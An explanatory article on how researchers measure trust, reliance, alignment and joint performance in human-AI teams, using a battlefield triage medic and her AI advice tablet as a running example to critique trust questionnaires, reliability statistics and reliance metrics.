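# Measuring trust and alignment in high-stakes human-AI teams, and why self-reported trust is weak evidence

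## Human-AI teams, trust, reliance and alignment: the basic terms

A human-AI team is at least one person and at least one AI system that must coordinate to complete a task. Hospitals, armed forces and emergency services are trying out such teams for life-and-death decisions, and researchers need a way to judge how well they work. Many researchers ask the human members how much they trust the AI. Others record what people do with the AI's advice, compare its choices with theirs, or score the team's results.

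An army medic reaches ten wounded people after an explosion and has to decide who needs treatment now and who can wait, which is called triage. A tablet reads each casualty's vital signs and recommends "now" or "later". Her trust in the system is her expectation that these recommendations will help her save people. Reliance means acting on them. The system's trustworthiness is how good the recommendations really are for this job, which she can only estimate. Behavioural alignment means that the recommendations match what she would have chosen herself, and perceived alignment means that she feels the system has the same priorities as she does. Joint performance is how well the medic and the tablet sort the casualties together.

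*FDA clears first AI software for hemorrhage triage of combat casualties* (Lagasse, 2024) describes a device of roughly this kind, an Android app that collects heart rate and blood pressure over Bluetooth and assesses the patient's risk of haemorrhage.

### Why high stakes make measurement hard

Triage errors are not equally harmful. Overtriage gives an urgent place to someone who could have waited, which wastes staff and time. Undertriage leaves a badly injured person waiting and can kill. Earlier studies cited in *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* treat 50% overtriage as acceptable but only 5% undertriage. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between the two. In the simulated incidents of *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time*, first responders sorted 83.6% of casualties correctly, with 12.6%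 overtriage and 3.7% undertriage. Suppose an AI adviser cut overtriage to 8% but raised undertriage to 6% (invented figures). Accuracy would rise to 86%, but undertriage would exceed the 5% limit.

Medics must also work quickly. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* cites an earlier report that mean triage time after the 2016 terrorist attack in Nice was 147 seconds. A medic working at that pace has little time to check advice and no time to fill in a questionnaire, so trust ratings mostly come from simulations or from memory.

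The events that matter most are also rare. If an adviser errs on one casualty in fifty, and errors are independent, about two thirds of twenty-casualty exercises will contain no wrong advice (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). Those exercises cannot show how the medic handles a bad recommendation, whatever she says afterwards about her trust in the adviser.

Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to score against. For *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, three senior emergency physicians independently reviewed 657 cases and disagreed on 155 of them (23.6%). They settled the disputes by discussion and majority vote, which is reasonable when the dispute is about how sick somebody is but works less well when it is about values. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) built 62 triage dilemmas for *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* in which every option is defensible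 and the choice depends on the decision-maker's leanings, such as sticking to protocol or saving the greatest number. Joint performance can't be scored against a right answer in such cases, which partly explains why researchers who study them turn to trust and alignment instead.

### Adviser, delegate, teammate

The tablet in the example is an adviser. It makes a recommendation for each casualty, and the medic decides. An observer can compare what she would have done without the advice with what she did after seeing it.

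A delegate decides alone once a person has handed it the job. In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) tested people's willingness to delegate, using methods from In the Moment, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the researchers first profiled how each participant made triage decisions, including whether they would treat an injured attacker before a victim. An AI system then played a "lead medic" whose priorities either matched or clashed with the participant's. Participants reviewed its decisions and said whether they would delegate to it. They learned that the medic was an AI only after the exercise, so their answers are about delegating to a colleague with certain priorities and don't by themselves show that they would delegate to a machine. The second phase of DARPA's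 programme, which began in April 2025, aims at delegation to machines, which Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* calls "human-off-the-loop delegation".

An AI teammate has its own role alongside the person, and each depends on the other's work. The fullest treatment is the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review written with military operations in mind. One experiment it covers put a synthetic teammate into a three-member crew controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. The software could communicate in restricted English but did not anticipate what information its human partners needed. They had to ask for it, which delayed target processing, and they gradually picked up the software's habits until coordination broke down across the crew. Asking whether people took or rejected the software's advice would have missed most of these problems.

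The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate" because it implies more than designers can deliver. He prefers terms such as "supertool", which make clear that the human is in control. The committee replied that soldiers have long worked with dogs and sea mammals, that team members must be interdependent but need not be equal, and that the human should generally keep authority. The broad sense of "human-AI team" also covers advisers and delegates, and most of the evidence on trust and reliance concerns advisers.

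### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under conditions of uncertainty and vulnerability. In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues describe this as the most common definition in AI research. Uncertainty matters because a medic who could verify every recommendation before acting would not need to trust the system. Vulnerability means that she, or someone she is responsible for, could be harmed if the system fails. A volunteer who sorts imaginary casualties on a laptop is not vulnerable in this sense, so it is at least debatable whether the rating she gives afterwards measures trust as Lee and See defined it.

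Their account puts trust in the middle of a sequence. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The beliefs are about what the system does and how well, how it works, and what its designers built it for. Together they make up perceived trustworthiness, which can be badly wrong. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can seem untrustworthy when it deserves trust, or trustworthy when it does not.

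Reliance comes last in the sequence, and many things besides trust can affect it. The medic may trust the tablet but have no time to look at it, or distrust it but follow it because she has nothing else to go on. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet shifted their judgements about as much in response to either.

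Published work uses these terms more loosely. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments on whether explaining an AI's output raises trust. The experiment that found an increase had counted how often people followed the AI, while the one that found no effect had used a questionnaire. Trust has a third meaning in DARPA's programme, where Turek (2024) describes the trust of interest as willingness to delegate difficult decisions, which is an intention in Lee and See's sequence.

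### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of too much trust. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little, so they rejected them and lost their benefits. A redesign that raises the medic's trust is therefore good if the tablet is nearly always right about bleeding, but dangerous if its assessments are no better than guesses.

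The medic's trust can be about right on average and still be of little use to her. Lee and See add two requirements. Trust should have resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust. It should also be specific, so that the medic trusts the tablet on blood loss and doubts it on blocked airways if it is good at assessing the first and poor at assessing the second. A single overall rating cannot record this pattern. Trust ratings are also hard to compare with capability. They usually use a scale such as 1 to 7, while capability might be measured as a percentage of correct recommendations, and the definition does not specify which rating would match 90%.

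Appropriate reliance, the behavioural counterpart of calibration, means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that the person has to be able to tell right advice from wrong. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get good results, but this is compliance rather than appropriate reliance.

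### Two senses of alignment

Behavioural alignment compares an AI's decisions with a target. Hu and colleagues scored an AI's choice as 1 if it matched the option labelled with a target value, such as high fairness, and 0 if it did not. The target can also be one medic's profile. In both cases, the score shows whether the choice matched the target, not whether it was a good decision.

Perceived alignment is a person's judgment of how well an AI system's goals match their own, and it can differ from actual alignment. The National Academies describe how an AI system that draws on broader information than its human partner may make recommendations that seem to serve different goals. If the tablet has information that a second group of wounded is ten minutes away and advises the medic to hold back her last units of blood, she may feel that it does not share her priorities even though it does.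 People can also perceive alignment that isn't there. Lee and See report that people tend to accept software more readily when its manner resembles their own, but a similar manner does not guarantee that the software will make the decisions they would.

Perceived alignment is also closely related to trust. Lee and See list the belief that another party's motives match one's own as one reason to trust that party. If a study finds that people who feel aligned with an AI also say they trust it, part of that result may come from asking nearly the same question twice.

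### How the measures come apart

In this invented example, the right answer is known for each of the medic's ten casualties, and she would sort seven correctly on her own. One possible adviser repeats her judgement. Another judges independently and is right about the three casualties she gets wrong, but wrong about two that she gets right, so it disagrees with her about five. All figures in the table are out of ten.

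| Adviser | What the medic does | Advice matches her own judgement | Final decision matches the advice | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats her judgement | Follows it | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Independent | Always follows it | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Independent | Never changes her mind | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Independent | Changes her mind only when it is right | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Independent | Changes her mind only when it is wrong | 5 | 7 | 5 |

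The adviser that always agrees has the highest possible scores for behavioural alignment and reliance, but the medic does only as well as she would have done without it. She may well trust it most. Raees and Papangelis note that people can place high trust in a system that agrees with them without having assessed its advice. The last two rows show a more serious problem with counting only how often people follow an AI. The counts, eight and seven, are similar, yet one medic sorts everyone correctly and the other gets half of them wrong.

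Agreement is useful when the AI is a delegate. If a system makes the same decisions the medic would, including the same mistakes, she can stop one casualty's bleeding while it triages the others. Dstl hopes for this kind of gain, with larger groups of casualties triaged and treated sooner. To detect it, a study would have to measure the number of patients treated and the time taken, as well as correct decisions.

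### Where the question comes from

Psychologists and engineers studied trust in machines well before today's AI, in process control, aviation and shipping. They worried that operators used automation too much or too little, and Lee and See's review organized that work around the idea of appropriate reliance. A National Academies committee applied this idea to AI in 2022. In its summary, the committee set out 57 research objectives and called for better measures of trust. It also forecast that year that AI would remain unfit to operate alone in many complex situations "for the foreseeable future", though the case for better measures does not depend on that forecast.

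The committee considered appropriate trust only one of four conditions a human-AI team must meet to outperform the person or the AI working alone (a standard researchers call synergy). People must also be able to predict what the system will do, decide accurately with its input, and control it in time. The committee also cited experiments in which well-calibrated trust failed to produce superior performance. When the person and the AI tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, calibration makes no difference because there is nothing to gain from choosing between them.

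Researchers have still relied heavily on self-report to measure trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which explicitly measured trust. Of those 57, 41 used self-report, 17 observed behaviour and 6 used some measure of calibration, with some studies using more than one method. Trust ratings, reliance, alignment and joint performance each describe something real about a medic and her tablet, but the question is which of them can support a claim that the team works better.

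## Trust questionnaires: what they ask and what else moves the score

### From twelve ticks to one number

The best-known trust questionnaire is a list of twelve statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Suppose the medic fills it in about her tablet after an exercise, rating each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five statements are unfavourable: the system is deceptive, it is underhanded, its actions will do harm, she is suspicious of it, and she is wary of it. The other seven are favourable: the system provides security, has integrity, is dependable and is reliable, and she is confident in it, can trust it and is familiar with it.

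She ticks 1, 1, 3, 5 and 2 for the unfavourable statements and 5, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 for the favourable ones. Agreement with an unfavourable statement means less trust, so the researcher reverse-scores those five answers by subtracting each from 8, which gives 7, 7, 5, 3 and 6. The twelve numbers add up to 62, so her average trust rating is 5.2.

Her 5 for wariness is probably the most useful answer on the form, since it might lead a designer to find out what the tablet gets wrong, but nobody could guess it from her average of 5.2. Other answers count towards the average but have little to do with trust. Integrity is hard to define for a device that reads blood pressure, and someone unsure what it means will probably tick the middle. Familiarity mostly reflects practice. If two training sessions raise the medic's familiarity answer from 2 to 6 and her other answers stay the same, her trust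 rating goes up by a third of a point.

The questionnaire is popular, but the original paper has gaps. Experts who review questionnaires on human-robot interaction for George Mason University's HRI Scale Database gave the paper six of the thirteen points on their checklist. Jian and colleagues did not define trust and reported no test of reliability or validity. They tested single words, turned them into statements by a process they did not describe, and may never have tested the statements. Other researchers have since done much of the missing work, mostly in the last few years.

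### What the other questionnaires cover

There are many other trust questionnaires. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn et al., 2021) describes sixteen kinds of self-report measure, and the supplement to *How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) gives the exact wording of many questionnaires. Hoffman and colleagues designed one for explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their output. The S-TIAS is a recent short form of the Jian questionnaire.

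| Questionnaire | Items | Subjects of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury | 12 | Deception, suspicion, harm, confidence, security, integrity, dependability, familiarity |
| Muir | 4 | Predictability, doing its job, faith in how it will cope in future, overall trust |
| Madsen and Gregor | 25 | Reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith, personal attachment |
| Körber | 19 | Competence, familiarity, understanding, the developers' intentions, trust |
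| Hoffman and colleagues | 8 | Confidence, predictability, reliability, safety, speed, wariness, comparison with a novice, liking |
| S-TIAS | 3 | Confidence, reliability, trust |
| Single question | 1 | Usually some version of "how much do you trust the system?" |

These lists are all meant to measure trust, but their items cover different things. One of Madsen and Gregor's items is "I would feel a sense of loss if the system was unavailable", and a medic could agree with that about a tablet she thinks is mediocre but is used to. Körber includes items about the developers, whom the medic may know nothing about. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compared trust scales statistically and found that they measure two different things. Some of this variety comes from disagreement about what trust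 is. Vereschak and colleagues list eleven definitions from the research they surveyed, and the most common, Lee and See's, was used in only 11% of it.

Some questionnaires ask for percentages. Schaefer's questionnaire for robots asks people what percentage of the time the robot will function successfully or make errors, and one by Ross asks, "What percentage of responses by Teammate A do you think were correct?" Researchers can check calibration by comparing these answers directly with the system's real performance, which they can't do with a score of 5.2 out of 7. But the answers measure beliefs about performance, and the medic might think the tablet is 90% accurate and still not want to stake a life on it.

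Kohn and colleagues found that researchers most often use a trust measure they made up themselves, often a single question or a slider. Muir and Moray used a more careful version in 1996, a 100-point trust rating followed by a question about how confident people were in that rating, but many later users dropped the second question. A single question takes a few seconds, so researchers can repeat it during a task. It may also detect changes in trust as well as longer questionnaires do. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared two validated questionnaires with a single question in a simulated COVID-19 triage scenario and found them equally sensitive. But researchers can't tell from a single question whether the person answered carefully or which aspect of the system they had in mind.

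### Why a high alpha is not enough

Researchers nearly always report a questionnaire's reliability as Cronbach's alpha. It rises when people who give a high answer to one item also give high answers to the others. If the answers to k items correlate at r on average (0 for no relation, 1 for perfect lockstep), the standardised version is:

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

By a common rule of thumb, anything above .80 is good.

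Alpha also rises with the number of items, so it is a poor test of whether the items measure the same thing. A hypothetical questionnaire might have six statements about trust and six about enjoying cold weather. If answers correlate at .6 within each half and not at all between halves, the average correlation over all 66 pairs of items is .27, and alpha is .82. That would usually count as a good scale, but the average of its twelve answers would be almost meaningless.

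Short questionnaires get a high alpha by asking nearly the same question several times. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg and asked them to imagine being the patient. In some versions an AI checked the technician's work. Participants rated the technician on three items: whether he was trustworthy, whether they had a good feeling about relying on him, and whether they could trust the information he presented. Those who had seen the AI also rated it, and the technician and AI as a team, on the same items. Alpha was .945 for the technician, .958 for the AI and .963 for the team. With only three items, alphas this high imply correlations of roughly .85 to .90 between them, so most participants gave nearly the same answer to all three.

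Alpha would have been just as high if each participant had formed one general impression of the scene and answered all nine items from it. Kim and colleagues varied whether the technician made mistakes, and they pooled the results with those of an earlier study on academic advising. Mistakes lowered all three ratings of the human expert but had no detectable effect on ratings of the team or of the AI, which gave correct guidance throughout. This pattern is at least some evidence that people were rating what the items named, although Kim and colleagues did not test directly whether mistakes affected ratings of the human more than ratings of the AI.

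In the same study, participants also rated the technician's expertise on seven items, which were very consistent with one another (alpha = .959). In the medical scenario, they rated his expertise 4.61 out of 7 when he checked his work against a reference book, 4.99 when he asked the AI for a check, and 5.71 when the AI monitored the scan automatically. His own performance was no better in the last version. Perhaps stopping to look something up made him seem unsure. A hospital that switched from books to automatic monitoring and tracked this score could easily conclude that its technicians had improved.

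### One score or two

Researchers can't tell from alpha how many things a questionnaire measures, so they use factor analysis. They start from the correlations between all pairs of items and look for the smallest number of underlying quantities, called factors, that could produce those correlations. The cold-weather questionnaire would need two. In an exploratory analysis, researchers infer the number of factors from the data, and in a confirmatory analysis, they test a structure specified in advance.

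Jian and colleagues thought their questionnaire had one factor, with trust and distrust as opposites, because the two correlated at −.95 to −.96 in their data. Scharowski and colleagues tested this in a much larger experiment with preregistered hypotheses and methods. They recruited US residents online and kept 1,485 after quality checks. Each participant watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, with one system behaving well and the other badly. The good car drove through a city without incident, while the bad one approached a crossing without appearing to slow for a pedestrian. The good chatbot answered simple factual questions correctly, while the bad one stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. After each video, participants filled in the Jian questionnaire and others on their mood and their trust in that particular situation.

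As expected, average trust was higher for the good chatbot than the bad one (4.57 vs. 2.00) and higher for the good car than the bad one (4.10 vs. 2.06). Distrust was lower for the good versions, both for the chatbots (2.31 vs. 4.81) and for the cars (2.90 vs. 4.95). Scharowski and colleagues then compared a one-factor model with a model that separates trust from distrust. Of the three measures of fit in the table, RMSEA and SRMR reflect how far a model misses the observed correlations, so lower is better. CFI reflects how much the model improves on one in which no items are related, so higher is better.

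| Measure of fit | Desired value | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR | .08 or below | .085 | .051 |
| CFI | .95 or above | .887 | .952 |

The one-factor model fails on all three fit measures. The two-factor model fits much better but still misses the RMSEA threshold by a wide margin. Trust and distrust correlated at −.70, so they share about half their variance. Alpha was .94 for the trust items and .88 for the distrust items.

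Merging trust and distrust scores can hide important differences, as two invented medics show. One has barely used the tablet and has no strong views, so she averages 2 on the trust items and 1 on the distrust items. Her colleague relies on it for bleeding but has learned to doubt it on airways, and averages 5 and 5.2. When the distrust items are reverse-scored and combined with the trust items, both medics get a trust rating of 4.1. Yet the first needs to try the tablet, while the second has a view of it that may be exactly right. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two averages separately, without reverse-scoring.

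It is harder to say whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes. All the distrust items are unfavourable and nearly all the trust items are favourable, so the two factors could reflect how people respond to wording. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but think theory and the mood data favour two attitudes. Positive mood correlated at .41 with trust and only −.17 with distrust, while negative mood correlated at .46 with distrust and −.32 with trust. This support is weaker than it looks, because if some people tick high on everything, all four correlations shift upwards, making the positive ones stronger and the negative ones weaker, as seen here. A better test would give different groups favourable and unfavourable versions of every statement. Dueber, Toland and colleagues used such a design with 2,019 people in *To Reverse Item Orientation or Not to Reverse Item Orientation*,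 for questionnaires on self-esteem, loneliness and belonging.

McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors but still averaged all twelve items, partly because alpha for the whole scale was .94. That is a weak reason, as the cold-weather example shows. Their better argument is that the merged score works for some purposes. In two studies of 270 people each, participants read about an AI application, such as a medical diagnosis app, that either performed well or didn't, or that either acted with integrity or didn't. Merged trust scores differed between the good and bad versions by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, which is very large. A researcher who only wants to know whether people rate one system above another can probably merge the scores safely, but one who wants to know why a rating is middling should score the two factors separately.

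McGrath and colleagues built the S-TIAS from the same data. They ranked the twelve items by how well each agreed with the rest and with people's stated intention to use the system. The top three were the statements about confidence in the system, its reliability and being able to trust it. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, these three items had an alpha of .97 and predicted intentions about as well as all twelve. The score also fell when the assistant lacked integrity, although none of the three items is about integrity. McGrath and colleagues count this as a strength, and it does help detect that something is wrong. But it also means that researchers can't tell from a low score whether people think the system is incompetent or dishonest.

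Both sets of studies used online volunteers who watched or read about an AI rather than working with one, and the AIs they compared were starkly different. A hospital is likely to face a smaller difference, such as that between a triage adviser that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 80% of the time. A questionnaire that separates a sensible chatbot from one that says the sky is brown may not separate those two advisers.

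### Rewording and new settings

Researchers often change a questionnaire to suit their study. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) replaced "the system" in the Jian items with "the automated decision aid". Scharowski and colleagues replaced it with "the AI". They cite an estimate by Vereschak and colleagues that more than half of publications make changes like this, and add that researchers rarely check the altered version again. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers the Jian questionnaire, warns that altering parts of a validated survey can easily spoil it.

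Trust ratings may differ depending on whether a questionnaire says "the AI" or "the system", even when the software is identical. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, cite an experiment by Langer and colleagues in which people considered the same system more complex and more competent when it was labelled "AI" than when it had labels such as "computer". In some applications, the "AI" label also reduced trust.

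Adapting a trust questionnaire for teamwork is a bigger change than rewording it, because most of these instruments assume one person supervising one machine. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises the concern that surveys developed for human teams or for automation may miss what is specific to teams of people and autonomous agents. The concern is reasonable, since the synthetic teammate in the remotely piloted aircraft study failed mainly by not sharing information in time, and no item in the Jian questionnaire covers that. Anyone using the 2025 paper's results should also read the corrigendum in the same volume.

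### Other reasons for a high score

Even with its original wording, the Jian questionnaire can push scores up. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that it biases answers towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. The strong wording of the opening statements may contribute to the bias. Few people will rate a triage tablet as deceptive or underhanded, or expect it to do harm. Someone who ticks 1 for those three statements and a neutral 4 for everything else scores 4.75, above the midpoint of 4, without having expressed any confidence in the tablet.

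This bias matters a great deal when a developer reports an average score of 4.8 and concludes that users trust the product. It matters less when a study compares two tablets using the same questionnaire, because both scores shift by a similar amount.

The order of the answer options can also affect the score. According to *The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality* (2025), people tend to choose options near the start of a scale. If "not at all" comes first, this tendency lowers agreement with both favourable and unfavourable statements. The Jian questionnaire has both kinds, so much of the effect cancels out after reverse-scoring. The S-TIAS has only favourable statements, so the full effect remains in its score.

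Agreeing by habit is the best-known problem of this kind, and reverse-scored items are the standard defence. Someone who ticks 6 for every statement without reading it scores 6.0 on the S-TIAS, 5.5 on Hoffman's questionnaire (which has seven favourable statements and one unfavourable one) and 4.3 on the Jian questionnaire. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reversed three more of Hoffman's items, so that half were unfavourable and the same person would score 4, the midpoint. However, some people misread negative statements, especially when tired or in a hurry, and mixing favourable and unfavourable wording may create the two-factor pattern that makes the Jian results so hard to interpret.

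People may also say what they think the researcher wants to hear. *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) lists social desirability, the wish to give acceptable answers, among the limits of self-reported trust. It is hard to establish how much this adds to trust ratings. Participants who watched a chatbot get the colour of the sky wrong could easily tell which answer Scharowski and colleagues expected, and some of the 2.6-point gap between the two chatbots may come from participants trying to oblige. The pressure is likely to be stronger in a real unit, where the person handing out the form may be the tablet's developer or an officer who argued for buying it. Anonymous answers help, as does hiding the purpose of the study, which Dstl did by telling participants only afterwards that the "lead medic" was an AI.

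Expectations are another influence, and experimenters have studied them by promising people AI help that does not exist. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch and colleagues, 2022) reports two such experiments, with 369 and 100 people. Participants solved equally hard word puzzles, and some were led to believe that an adaptive AI was supporting them. Those who believed they had AI support expected to do better, and they still thought so after finishing. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), participants performed better and responded faster with a fake AI even after experimenters had told them to expect poor performance.

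Von Felten and colleagues found a more limited effect. Their 28 student participants clicked on targets with the same ordinary office mouse under three descriptions: plain, "enhanced with predictive AI", and guided by a body sensor and machine learning. The researchers even staged a small setup error to make the deception convincing. Participants expected to do better with the supposed AI, but afterwards they rated the three versions about equally for workload and ease of use, and their speed and accuracy did not differ. The study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed small ones. One explanation for the mixed results is that people know how a mouse should feel and soon notice that nothing has changed, whereas they have no such standard for help with word puzzles. A medic with a new triage adviser is probably closer to the word-puzzle case.

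Most of these outcomes were expectations, workload, usability or performance rather than trust, so applying the findings to trust ratings requires a further inference. This matters for personalised systems because telling users that the AI has adapted to them is the same kind of promise. If one group of medics hears this and another doesn't, their ratings may differ even if their tablets are identical. Giving both groups the same description avoids this problem.

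Lastly, a rating given at the end of a session depends on what the person remembers. Ficke and colleagues mention inaccurate retrospective judgement as a further limit of self-report. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, people rated their trust after every trial of a recognition task in which an automated aid gave advice. Bad advice lowered trust more than good advice raised it, and the drop was larger when the person's final answer was also wrong. A tablet that makes its one mistake on the nineteenth casualty may well get a lower rating than an equally accurate one that makes it on the second. Researchers can vary when the errors occur, or ask about trust more often, using the S-TIAS that McGrath and colleagues designed for this. But every extra form interrupts the medic and may prompt her to think about the tablet in ways she otherwise wouldn't.

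### Ordered steps are not equal steps

All the averages so far assume that the steps of a Likert item are equally spaced. The steps are ordered, so a 6 means more agreement than a 5, but the gap between 5 and 6 may not equal the gap between 6 and 7. For example, many people may tick 6 when they are fairly satisfied and save 7 for something they would trust with their own child.

In this invented example, four medics rate each of two tablets on the statement "I can trust the system". The last column assumes that a 7 means much stronger trust than a 6, equal to a 10 on an evenly spaced scale.

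| Tablet | Answers | Average of the steps | Average if a 7 is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 7, 7 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| B | 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Tablet B is ahead of tablet A on the ordinary average but behind it on the other. The answers are the same in both columns, and only an assumption about spacing has changed. Neither average shows that the medics disagree sharply about tablet A.

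For *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), Liddell and Kruschke searched three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert items. Every article that analysed such data treated the steps as equally spaced. Liddell and Kruschke showed that this can produce false differences, hide real ones, and even reverse their direction, as in the table. Averaging several items does not fix the problem, so it can also affect a twelve-item questionnaire.

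They recommend ordinal models, which assume that each person's trust lies somewhere on a continuous line and that the answer steps divide the line into stretches that may differ in length. The model estimates the boundaries from how often people choose each step, then compares groups on the line itself. If many people tick 6 and hardly anyone ticks 7, the model places the last boundary far toward the high end of the line. The method usually also assumes that trust follows a bell-shaped distribution and that both groups use the boundaries in the same way, and it needs data from far more than four medics.

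The choice of statistical method can change a conclusion. Kim and colleagues asked people how likely they would be to use the technician or adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 7, and tested whether the answer depended on a particular combination of the setting, the expert's performance and the way AI entered the work. The ordinary analysis of averages gave a p-value of .054, just above the conventional .05 threshold. An ordinal model of the same answers gave .005. Kim and colleagues sensibly treat this result as exploratory, since they had planned to rely on the ordinary analysis. Researchers should commit to an ordinal model before collecting data, because choosing a method after seeing both results would let them pick the conclusion they prefer.

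### The case for asking

Trust questionnaires are still worth using despite these problems. Scharowski and colleagues point out that if trust is an attitude, a study that records only behaviour has not measured it, because people also follow advice for other reasons. Interviews can reveal those reasons, but they are also self-report. In 2021, Kohn and colleagues hoped that brain activity might one day offer a more direct measure, but judged that researchers had made little use of it.

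Validated questionnaires with several items remove some of the faults of self-report. Fixed wording makes studies comparable, reverse-scored items offset respondents' habit of agreeing, and a tested factor structure shows which answers belong together. A homemade single question has none of these protections, though the triage study suggests it may be good enough for tracking changes over time.

Of the remaining influences, habitual agreement and the wish to please distort the report, so the rating misstates how much the medic trusts the tablet. A flattering label or a recent mistake may instead change her trust itself, in which case her rating is accurate. Researchers would then be wrong to attribute the change to the quality of the system, and they can prevent this only through the design of the study, by keeping descriptions identical and varying when the system's errors occur. No improvement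 to the questionnaire can show whether a higher rating also means that she will act differently.

Ratings are most useful when they lead to a follow-up question. The medic in the opening example ticked 5 for "I am wary of the system". Asking her why would take half a minute, and if she mentioned airways, the developers would know what to test next.

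## Measuring reliance: when people follow AI advice and when they should

### Answer, advice, answer again

People can change their opinion of a system without changing how they use it, so researchers have to observe decisions to learn about reliance. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

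Researchers also need to know what the person would have decided without the advice, so they usually ask twice. The medic examines a casualty and answers "now" or "later", sees the tablet's recommendation, and then gives her final answer. Psychologists first used this procedure to study how people take advice from one another. They call it the judge-advisor system, where the judge is the person who decides. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an answer before showing the advice.

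Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran a typical reliance experiment. Their 199 online participants each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw the AI's verdict after each answer, and could then change their answer. Half also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. Without explanations, participants' accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. With explanations, it rose from 53.9% to 56.3%.

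The alternative is to show the case and the advice together. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer this design for two reasons. In many real jobs, nobody makes an independent decision before the AI gives its recommendation, and people who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. A medic who has just said "later" might keep that answer, even though she would have accepted the tablet's "now" if she had seen it first.

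But if the tablet recommends "now" and the medic chooses it in this design, the researcher can't tell whether she followed the advice or would have chosen the same anyway. A control group working without the AI helps a little by showing how often medics choose "now" for that casualty, but it doesn't show which medics the advice swayed. Asking twice is therefore better for finding out how advice affects individual decisions, although showing the advice at once is better for finding out how a tablet will perform in the field.

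### Simple measures and how they fail

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the AI's recommendation. It is high whenever the person and the AI think alike, even if the person never looks at the screen. Switching avoids this problem by counting only the cases in which they disagreed at first:

switching rate = changes to the AI's answer / initial disagreements

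A high switching rate does show that advice changes decisions. It does not show whether the changes were improvements.

When the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the medic estimates that a casualty has lost 800 ml of blood, the tablet says 1,200 ml and she settles on 1,000 ml, the weight is 0.5. Whether that weight is right depends on the true loss. If it is 1,000 ml, her final estimate is exactly right. If it is 1,200 ml, she should have adopted the tablet's figure, and if it is 700 ml, she should have kept her own. The measure is also misleading when the medic's first estimate and the tablet's are close. If the tablet says 820 ml and she changes her estimate from 800 ml to 860 ml for reasons of her own, the weight is 3.

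The delegation rate is the share of cases that a person hands over entirely to the AI. A medic may delegate because she is too busy to handle every case herself, and the rate does not show whether she kept the cases she was better at than the AI. She also gives no answer of her own on the delegated cases to compare with the AI's.

Some researchers record how long people spend checking the advice, but this time is hard to interpret. A medic who spends ten seconds on a recommendation may have checked it carefully, faced a difficult casualty or been interrupted. If the wound is in plain view, two seconds may be enough. The medic can also check for a full minute and still accept a recommendation that is wrong.

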